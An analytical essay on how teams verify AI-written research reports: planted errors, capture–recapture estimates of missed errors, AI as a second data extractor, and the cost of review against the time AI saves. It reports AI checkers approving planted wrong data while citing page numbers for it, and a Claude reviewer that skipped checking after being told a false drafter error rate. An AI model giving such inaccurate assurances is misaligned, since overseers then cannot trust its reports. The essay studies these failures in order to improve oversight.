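The last step is to remove the planted errors before publication. If the reviewer catches seven of ten, three remain in the text, and correcting them from memory can introduce new mistakes. The reviewer may also have changed a correct sentence to match a planted figure. A program should search the final text for the wording of every planted error, and a person should recheck any edits that relied on one.

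### Do planted errors keep detection up?

Airports use planted threats partly to counter the low-prevalence effect, but most of the evidence that this works comes from laboratories. Becker and colleagues used eye tracking to find out why planted targets helped people find rare letters. Their 32 students detected 75.6% of the rare targets when planted ones were mixed in and 68.0% when they were not. With planted targets, the students looked earlier at shapes that resembled the more common planted letter, but they did not examine more of the display. In another experiment, planting only one of two letters did not improve detection of the other.

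*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared planted targets with a second reader at about the same workload. Volunteers searched noisy images, 4% of which contained a target. In one condition, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, only one person read each image at first, and the time saved went to extra images with known targets, which raised prevalence to 44%. In the experiment with the more realistic, tumour-like targets, people in the planted-target condition found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from noise was about the same. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, but with only seven pairs of initial readers per experiment, they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

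A team might still welcome this change if missed errors do much more harm than false alarms. But the timing of feedback matters. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which feedback given only during bursts of frequent targets kept people readier to report targets afterwards. Feedback on every item would work against this by reminding people how rare targets are. Teams should therefore tell reviewers how they did on planted errors, but not confirm every ordinary claim that was correct. Reviewers also need to understand that a claim can be wrong even if nobody planted an error in it.

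### Estimating what the reviewer missed

Suppose a reviewer catches 7 of 10 planted errors and also finds 7 real ones. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the reviewer has found 70% of them, and the estimated number of real errors is

$$7\div\frac{7}{10}=10.$$

About three real errors therefore remain in the report.

Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Catching 7 of 10 is consistent with a true rate from 35% to 93%, so between 1 and 13 real errors could remain. With 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 9 percentage points either side of 70%. A team would normally have to spread that many over several reports.

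Comparing individual reviewers also takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 airport officers over four years. About 100 per officer were enough for a rough comparison when the threats were reasonably hard. Experts recommend higher reliability before a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and reaching it took 214 per officer on average. More were needed when officers caught nearly all the planted threats, because the scores no longer separated good officers from very good ones. A team that pays reviewers for catching planted errors would need similar numbers to pay them fairly.

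The airport scores did predict performance on real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through security. An officer whose score on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But officers found only 79% of these items, a lower rate than for planted threats. Scores on planted threats can therefore show which officers are better but overstate the share of real items they catch.

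One reason is that some planted threats look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 officers examine 600 X-ray images with planted threats. In about one in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other items, which made it easier to spot. Without this flaw, the miss rate at the airport would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The effect was small, but a clumsy edit to an AI's fluent prose might stand out much more.

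The size of planted errors also affects how often reviewers catch them. *EduPanel* (2026) planted wrong ratings among an AI's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check them. The experts caught 29% of the planted ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. A team that plants mostly large errors will overestimate how many small ones its reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones, the seven real errors they found in the example imply a total of 14, with seven still in the report.

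Planted errors are hard to make realistic. Litvak, whose first set proved too easy, made one of the harder errors by deleting the sentence that explained how a psychology paper had calculated its main measure. Zubeldia and colleagues planted subtle, clear and blatant errors of each kind and spread them over three copies of each paper, so that no copy contained more than four. They warn that even this mix may not match natural errors. A team can make its planted errors more realistic by reusing its agent's past mistakes, or by imitating them as DeepFact did for its hidden claims.

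Planting errors may also change the detection rate the team wants to measure. Adding ten errors to a 200-claim report that already has two raises the share of claims with errors from 1% to 6%. If reviewers find errors more readily when errors are common, they will do worse on reports without planted ones. Airports avoid this problem by planting threats all the time.

### Two reviewers and the errors neither finds

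A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate the remaining errors without planting any. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose Ana finds 12 errors and Ben, working separately, finds 10, including 6 of Ana's. Ben has found half of Ana's errors. If he finds half of all errors, his 10 imply a total of 20. In general, if two reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors with $m$ in common, the estimate is

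$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20.$$

Together they have found $12+10-6=16$ different errors, so about four remain.

This estimate is too low if Ana and Ben tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the report contains the 20 errors above plus 10 dropped qualifiers that neither of them knows how to recognise. They will still find 12 and 10 errors with 6 in common, and conclude that 4 remain when the true number is 14.

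Smaller overlaps in what reviewers miss also make the estimate too low. If two reviewers each catch half of 100 errors, and the correlation between their catches is 0.27, as it was for Skepthical and Claude Code in the astrophysics audit, they will find about 68 errors between them. The estimated total from the formula will be 79, so they will expect about 10 more errors when 32 remain.

Metzger's translation data give a real example. One automatic score put 139 major errors in the riskiest 20% of the test set, another put 147 there, and 128 of these were the same. Together the two scores caught 158 errors, and the formula estimates a total of about 160, so they should have missed almost none. But the AI judges had found 207 major errors, so both scores missed the same 49. The scores caught nearly all the same errors because both rated the obviously bad translations as risky.

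False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If two of the 12 errors Ana reported and two of the 10 Ben reported were false alarms, the correct estimate would be about 13, not 20. The team therefore has to confirm each reported error before calculating. It also needs enough errors for the formula to work. If a report has only two, the reviewers may well find none in common, and the formula then requires dividing by zero. For nearly correct reports, a team would have to combine the counts from many reports.

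The evidence conflicts on how much a second reader improves detection when targets are rare. Chen and Howe cite earlier work by Wolfe's team in which people tended to miss the same targets as their partners. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which reading in pairs significantly reduced misses, and a study in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different type.

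Reviewers of reports could divide the work in this way, with one comparing figures with sources and the other looking for overstated conclusions and missing evidence. But they would find few of the same errors, so capture–recapture would greatly overestimate the number remaining. A team that wants to divide the work and still estimate the remaining errors could split the checking by type of error for most of the report and have both reviewers check everything in one randomly chosen part.

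### Double extraction, with AI as one of the two

Researchers who write systematic reviews copy facts such as patient numbers and treatment results from each study into a table. They already use second reviewers for this task, which is much like checking a report. According to *Harnessing Large‐Language Models for Efficient Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, the best practice is for two people to extract the data separately, and the minimum is for one person to extract them and another to verify them.

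Separate extraction takes more work because two people do the whole job, but neither can be swayed by the other's answer. Someone who verifies an existing table sees a plausible number before looking for the right one. The Greek teachers who left much of a wrong score in place had the same disadvantage. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* notes that wrong or missing entries can still survive double extraction, even after the two people have compared their tables and settled the differences. This can happen when both people misread an ambiguous table in the same way.

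Several teams have tested replacing one of the two people with AI. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared two tools with human double extraction on 30 articles. Elicit, an AI research assistant, found 92% of the items it should have, and 92% of the items it extracted were correct. ChatGPT found 89%, and 91% of its extracted items were correct. An AI with these error rates would be a poor sole extractor, but it can still be useful as one of two, because a person investigates each disagreement. The most important figure is how often the AI and the human make the same mistake, which these scores don't measure.

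AI can save time on data extraction. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, AI extraction followed by human review took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than human extraction. The AI agreed with human extractors on 91% of items in one review and 89% in another. Its accuracy may differ from these rates, because the humans may have been wrong in some of the disagreements.

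*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised trial, found a smaller saving. Participants took an average of 27.5 minutes with AI help and 34.5 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance. All the extracted items were correct, but there were only 9 with AI and 11 without. By the exact form of the rule of three, 9 correct items out of 9 are compatible with an error rate of up to 28%, so the trial provides almost no evidence that AI help is safe.

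An AI may do much worse when it verifies a person's table than when it extracts the data itself. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a human extraction from ten sources and asked an AI to check it. The AI approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed all 40 cells where swapped columns and rows had put wrong data. It even cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries. Newer models may do better, but a team can avoid relying on the AI's verdict by having it fill in its own table without seeing the human one. A simple program can then compare the two tables and send every mismatch to a person. Swapped columns would show up wherever the AI had extracted the right values.

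## When checking costs more time than AI saves

Every check uses up some of the time the AI saved. A team that spends 30 hours reviewing a report it could have written in 25 has lost time, even if the review caught every error. But if the team skips the review, it may lose more later, when someone acts on a wrong claim.

### What counts as time saved

The net saving from using AI on a piece of work is

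$$S=H-(P+L+V+F)-E\,c.$$

$H$ is the time the work takes without AI. With AI, a person spends time $P$ instructing it, $L$ waiting, $V$ checking the result and $F$ repairing the errors they find. Waiting counts only if the person can't do anything else in the meantime. $E$ is how many more errors go undetected than in work done by hand, and $c$ is the time lost later to each one. $E$ can be negative, because AI sometimes prevents mistakes that people would have made.

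Lijo illustrates the last term with two imaginary analysts. Both receive an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. The first checks the draft against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second reads it, likes it and finishes in 6. Counting only the time spent on the brief, the second analyst saved 84 minutes and the first saved 56. But if each wrong figure takes more than 14 minutes to sort out later, the first analyst saved more time overall. If each takes more than 42 minutes, the second would have done better to write the brief by hand.

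When AI saves time but lets more errors through, setting $S$ to zero gives the break-even error cost:

$$c^*=\frac{H-(P+L+V+F)}{E}.$$

Using AI is worthwhile only if the time it saves outweighs the harm from the extra errors that escape. Lijo calculated the break-even point for an experiment in which management consultants worked on a task that the experimenters had chosen because AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 0.245 more errors, which is about 47 minutes saved for each extra error. Bad advice to a client could easily do more harm than losing 47 minutes of work.

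### The review ceiling

Even a perfect AI can't make work faster than instructing, waiting and reviewing allow. If someone reviews every draft, the speed-up is at most

$$\frac{H}{P+L+V}.$$

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected realistic tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. The professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task for a set of 220 tasks. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so it was about 90 times as fast. But experts took 109 minutes to assess a draft, so with review the speed-up can't exceed $404/(4.5+109)$, or about 3.6. Even instant drafts would raise this limit only to 3.7. Both limits are approximate because the 109 minutes is how long graders took to compare pieces of work, and an ordinary review may take more or less time.

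The actual speed-up also depends on how many drafts are good enough to use. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's 39% of the time. The speed-up is 1.12 if the expert redoes a task from scratch whenever the draft is unusable, as Patwardhan and colleagues assumed, and 1.39 if the expert keeps requesting new drafts until one is good enough.

Under the first assumption, GPT-5 saves time only if at least 28% of its drafts pass, because producing and reviewing a draft takes 28% as long as doing the task by hand. Only 12.5% of GPT-4o's drafts passed. Experts using it would have worked at 0.87 times their normal speed, or 0.46 times if they had kept asking for new drafts.

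The GPT-5 estimates may be too low, since other experts most often rated its losing drafts "acceptable but subpar", and many of those probably needed repairs rather than a fresh start. But the calculation also assumes reviewers catch every error and leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures. Newer models should produce more usable drafts. If 80% passed, the speed-up would be about 2.1, still well below the ceiling. Once most drafts pass, further gains must come mainly from faster review.

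### How long to keep checking

The ceiling is based on a fixed review time, but a reviewer can choose how long to check. In Lijo's October 2026 model, a draft contains one error with probability $q$ and otherwise none. The chance of finding the error follows the detection curve, with a mean search time of $\kappa$ minutes. Repairing a found error takes $R$ minutes, while a missed error takes up $c$ minutes later.

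After $V$ minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the reviewer hasn't found is $q\,e^{-V/\kappa}$. One more minute finds it with about $1/\kappa$ of that probability, and finding it saves $c-R$ minutes. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking saves only a minute on average:

$$\frac{q\,e^{-V/\kappa}}{\kappa}\,(c-R)=1.$$

Solving for $V$ gives the best checking time:

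$$V^*=\kappa\ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger},\qquad\text{where}\qquad q^\dagger=\frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

If $q$ is below $q^\dagger$, checking doesn't pay at all. With the costs in Lijo's earlier example ($\kappa=5$, $R=10$ and $c=600$ minutes), $q^\dagger$ is $5/590$, or about 0.85%, and the model gives these results:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time (minutes) | Errors caught | Drafts with an escaped error | Average total cost (minutes) |
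|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% | 25.8 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| 3% | 6.3 | 72% | 0.85% | 11.6 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0 |

The total cost covers checking, repairs and the later cost of missed errors. Above $q^\dagger$, the reviewer always stops when the chance of an unfound error has fallen to 0.85%, so a better AI shortens the work but doesn't lower the chance that an error remains. As the AI improves, the detection rate falls from 97% to 15% because even a careful reviewer has less reason to look.

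Halving the mean search time from 5 minutes to 2.5 halves the escaped error rate to 0.42%. When 10% of drafts contain an error, it also cuts the optimal checking time from 12.3 minutes to 7.9.

A reviewer who bears a tenth of the loss from a missed error would check only if more than 10% of drafts contained an error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study this conflict of interest with a related model in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. They show that some workers rationally delegate too much to the AI and check too little, and that a better AI can make their work worse for the employer. A small difference in checking skill can determine whether a worker accepts the AI's output unchecked or instead checks it or does the task by hand.

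### When a better AI leaves more errors, or fewer

The escaped error rate stays constant only if $\kappa$ stays the same as errors become rarer. If people search less effectively when errors are rare, a better AI could leave more errors in the finished work. Suppose the share of drafts with an error falls from 10% to 2%, but the mean search time doubles to 10 minutes because the reviewer's attention drifts. The break-even rate $q^\dagger$ rises to 1.7%. A reviewer who knows their search is slower will check for only 1.7 minutes, and 1.7% of drafts will contain an escaped error, twice as many as before. The average total time lost to checking and escaped errors still falls from 18 minutes to 12, so the better AI is worth having, but people who rely on the drafts will encounter more errors.

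Errors that reviewers can't recognise have the opposite effect. If the reviewer can never recognise 30% of errors, the escaped error rate becomes $0.3q+0.85\%$ wherever checking is worth the time. This rate falls from 3.9% to 1.8% when $q$ falls from 10% to 3%. A more accurate agent can therefore leave fewer errors in reports, because it makes fewer of the mistakes that checking can't catch, such as confusing two terms that the reviewer also confuses.

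Lijo also tested the assumption that the reviewer checks the whole draft for a set time. If the reviewer instead stops after finding an error, the escaped error rate is 0.60% when 30% of drafts contain an error and 0.84% when 2% do, so the rate rises slightly as the AI improves. These results apply to short drafts with at most one important error. A 200-claim report may have several, and a reviewer who finds one has reason to look for others of the same kind.

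### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people. A Claude model checked briefs with nine company figures each. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it nearly always looked up either every figure or none. It checked nothing in about three quarters of briefs at a 2% error rate, everything in 54% of briefs at 5%, and everything in all briefs from 10% upward. The model instead predicts that checking increases gradually. The test also couldn't show whether escaped errors stay constant, because nine lookups were enough to find every wrong figure.

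When the reviewer was told that the drafter's error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Based on the time values in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. Lijo also tried adding a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews the model labeled the 3% figure unverified and still checked nothing.

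In the theoretical model, trusting an AI too much wastes more of a reviewer's time than trusting it too little. With a mean search time of 5 minutes and a high enough error rate, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per draft on average, compared with 7 minutes for one who believes they are ten times more common. A reviewer who is unsure of an agent's error rate should therefore assume a fairly high one.

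Review is sometimes a waste. Claude Haiku 5.5, the model that drafted the briefs, made no errors in 140 of them, so Lijo had to plant all the wrong figures. In a separate comparison, having a stronger Claude model review Haiku's drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the briefs itself. Neither method let an error through. By the rule of three, 140 clean briefs put the error rate below about 2.1%, less than the 4.5% needed to justify checking. But the briefs only required copying nine figures from known filings, which is much easier than researching a long report on the open web.

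### Review as a bottleneck at work

Most of the field evidence on whether AI saves time once people have checked its work comes from programming. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. Lijo used METR's data on 246 tasks and 16 developers to reproduce the result that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points. They spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing their code after other people reviewed it when they had used AI, and 9.7 minutes when they had not, though this difference could be due to chance.

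The slowdown was measured with older AI tools. For a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that the true saving was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. They also consider the recorded times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once.

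A more recent pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), found a large gain on a task where a program can measure the result. People had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much time either saves over working without AI. Reviewers also have no comparable automatic measure of a research report's quality.

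He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that told its developers to double their output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from 802 developers. Average output per developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total output roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing it grew only by half:

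| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company mostly handled the extra work through less careful human review and more frequent automated review. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality didn't visibly suffer. But He and colleagues point out that reversals miss many defects. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had a generous AI budget and new code.

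Open-source AI projects show a weaker version of this pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and that the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such signs. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among contributors who appeared to run fleets of agents, however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that people's capacity to check AI's work will increasingly limit how much value the economy gets from it. The company's experience fits that argument but doesn't establish how much value the missing reviews would have added.

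### Three ways to review a 200-claim report

A team could review a whole report, check only its riskiest claims, or have people judge an AI checker's objections. The comparison below uses a report with 200 claims, of which 1% are wrong, so it contains two errors on average. It makes these further assumptions:

- Writing the report by hand would take 30 hours and leave no errors. Instructing the agent and waiting for it takes half an hour.
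- Checking a claim, or judging an objection to one, takes 6 minutes. Confirming and repairing each claim marked as wrong takes another 15, and this step clears every false alarm.
- Without an AI checker, the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong claims they check and marks 5% of the correct ones as wrong.
- In the risk-based review, software picks 40 claims that contain 60% of the errors, about what the better risk scores achieved on translations.
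- The AI checker flags 80% of wrong claims and 8% of correct ones, roughly like the best checker in DeepFact. The reviewer accepts 80% of its correct objections and 5% of its false ones.

In the full review, for example, checking takes 20 hours. The reviewer marks about 11 claims as wrong, mostly false alarms, and spends another 2.8 hours on them. With the half hour for the agent, the total is 23.3 hours.

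Each protocol has two break-even points for the time lost to a missed error. The first is the review time divided by the number of errors caught. If a missed error loses the team less time than this, the team should skip the review. The second is the time saved compared with writing by hand, divided by the number of missed errors. If a missed error loses the team more time than this, the team should write the report itself.

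| Protocol | Human hours | Errors that escape | Beats no review if an escaped error costs more than | Beats writing by hand if an escaped error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.5 | 2.0 | – | 15 hours |
| Full review | 23.3 | 0.8 | 19 hours | 8 hours |
| Risk-based review | 5.2 | 1.3 | 6.5 hours | 19 hours |
| AI checker plus human judgment | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 hours | 38 hours |

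Full review is never the best choice under these assumptions. It is worthwhile only if an escaped error would lose the team more than 19 hours, and in that case the team should write the report by hand. Risk-based review makes sense over a wide range of losses, although it leaves more errors than full review. The AI checker does best on both time and errors because it directs the reviewer to about 17 claims, which contain on average 1.6 of the two errors.

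A full review can also take far longer than 20 hours. Huang and colleagues needed 25 minutes per claim for DeepFact. At that rate, a full review would take about 87 hours, nearly three times as long as writing the report. Their first pass took roughly 17 minutes per claim, which would mean 55 hours. These are upper estimates, because the researchers chose important and risky claims, and reports full of such claims would also take longer to write by hand. The AI checker protocol would take about 8 hours, even at 25 minutes per objection.

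But its advantage depends heavily on the checker's detection rate. The best system in the astrophysics audit caught only 47% of planted citation errors. With a checker like that, about 1.2 errors would escape, almost as many as in the risk-based review. The reviewer could also check the 40 riskiest claims that the checker didn't flag. This would take about 4.6 hours and catch about 0.4 errors on average, so it would be worthwhile if catching an error saved more than about 12 hours. With the original checker, which leaves fewer errors unflagged, the same extra review would catch only 0.14 errors on average, so catching an error would have to save more than about 31 hours.

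Assuming that handwritten reports contain no errors favours writing by hand. If they would contain half an error on average, full review beats writing by hand as long as each error left in the report wastes less than about 22 hours. Full review then beats both writing by hand and no review only when that loss is between 19 and 22 hours, and the AI checker still does better.

Rarer errors make every protocol harder to justify. If only 0.1% of claims are wrong, full review is worth doing only if an undetected error wastes more than about 190 hours, and the AI checker protocol only if it wastes more than about 14. These figures assume that reviewers catch the same share of errors when errors are rarer. If they caught a smaller share, the break-even points would be higher. In the original report, for example, cutting the full reviewer's detection rate from 60% to 30% would double the break-even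 point for full review from 19 hours to 38.

Huang and colleagues report that the GPT-4.1 version of their AI checker cost $1.16 per claim, or $232 for 200 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the total to $42, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%. Even $232 is small compared with the cost of 20 hours of a specialist's time.

### Making claims cheaper to check

An agent could save its reviewers time by quoting the exact supporting passage beside each claim, with a link to its place in the source. Suppose this cuts the time to check a claim from 6 minutes to 2. A full review would then take about 10 hours in total instead of 23. Full review would be better than no review if an escaped error wasted more than 8 hours, and better than writing the report by hand if the error wasted less than 25, so it would make sense over a wide range.

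A program should confirm that every quotation appears word for word in the source, since an agent can invent a quotation as easily as a claim. The reviewer should also be able to open the surrounding text, because the next sentence may qualify the quotation. Even a genuine quotation shows only the evidence the agent chose. Quotations would help reviewers most with wrong figures and misattributed findings, and least with omissions or conclusions that other sources contradict.

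Some claims don't have a single supporting passage. Huang and colleagues found that the evidence for claims in research reports is often spread across a document, which is one reason checkers that read only short snippets did badly. If a growth rate is calculated from two sales figures, the agent could quote both and show the arithmetic. If a conclusion is drawn from several studies, it could list each study's finding and explain how the findings lead to the conclusion.

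Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, proposes recording these connections in a "blueprint", a map of a paper's claims, evidence and assumptions. The author would set out the argument once, and every later reader could check individual links instead of having to reconstruct the argument from the text, as reviewers do now. Ma built a prototype but does not report how much time it saves. Making a good map takes expert judgment, so it is more likely to be worthwhile for a report that many people will check than for one with a single reader.

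A team can also leave some claims unchecked until a decision depends on them, as Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) recommend in *Managing Verification Debt*. They use "verification debt" to mean the checking still to be done on claims that people already rely on. Before each major decision, someone would check the claims behind it or explicitly accept the risk of not checking them. If a decision depends on 15 of a report's 200 claims, checking those at DeepFact's 25 minutes each would take a little over 6 hours. The team would have to mark the other 185 as unchecked so that nobody later assumes they were reviewed.
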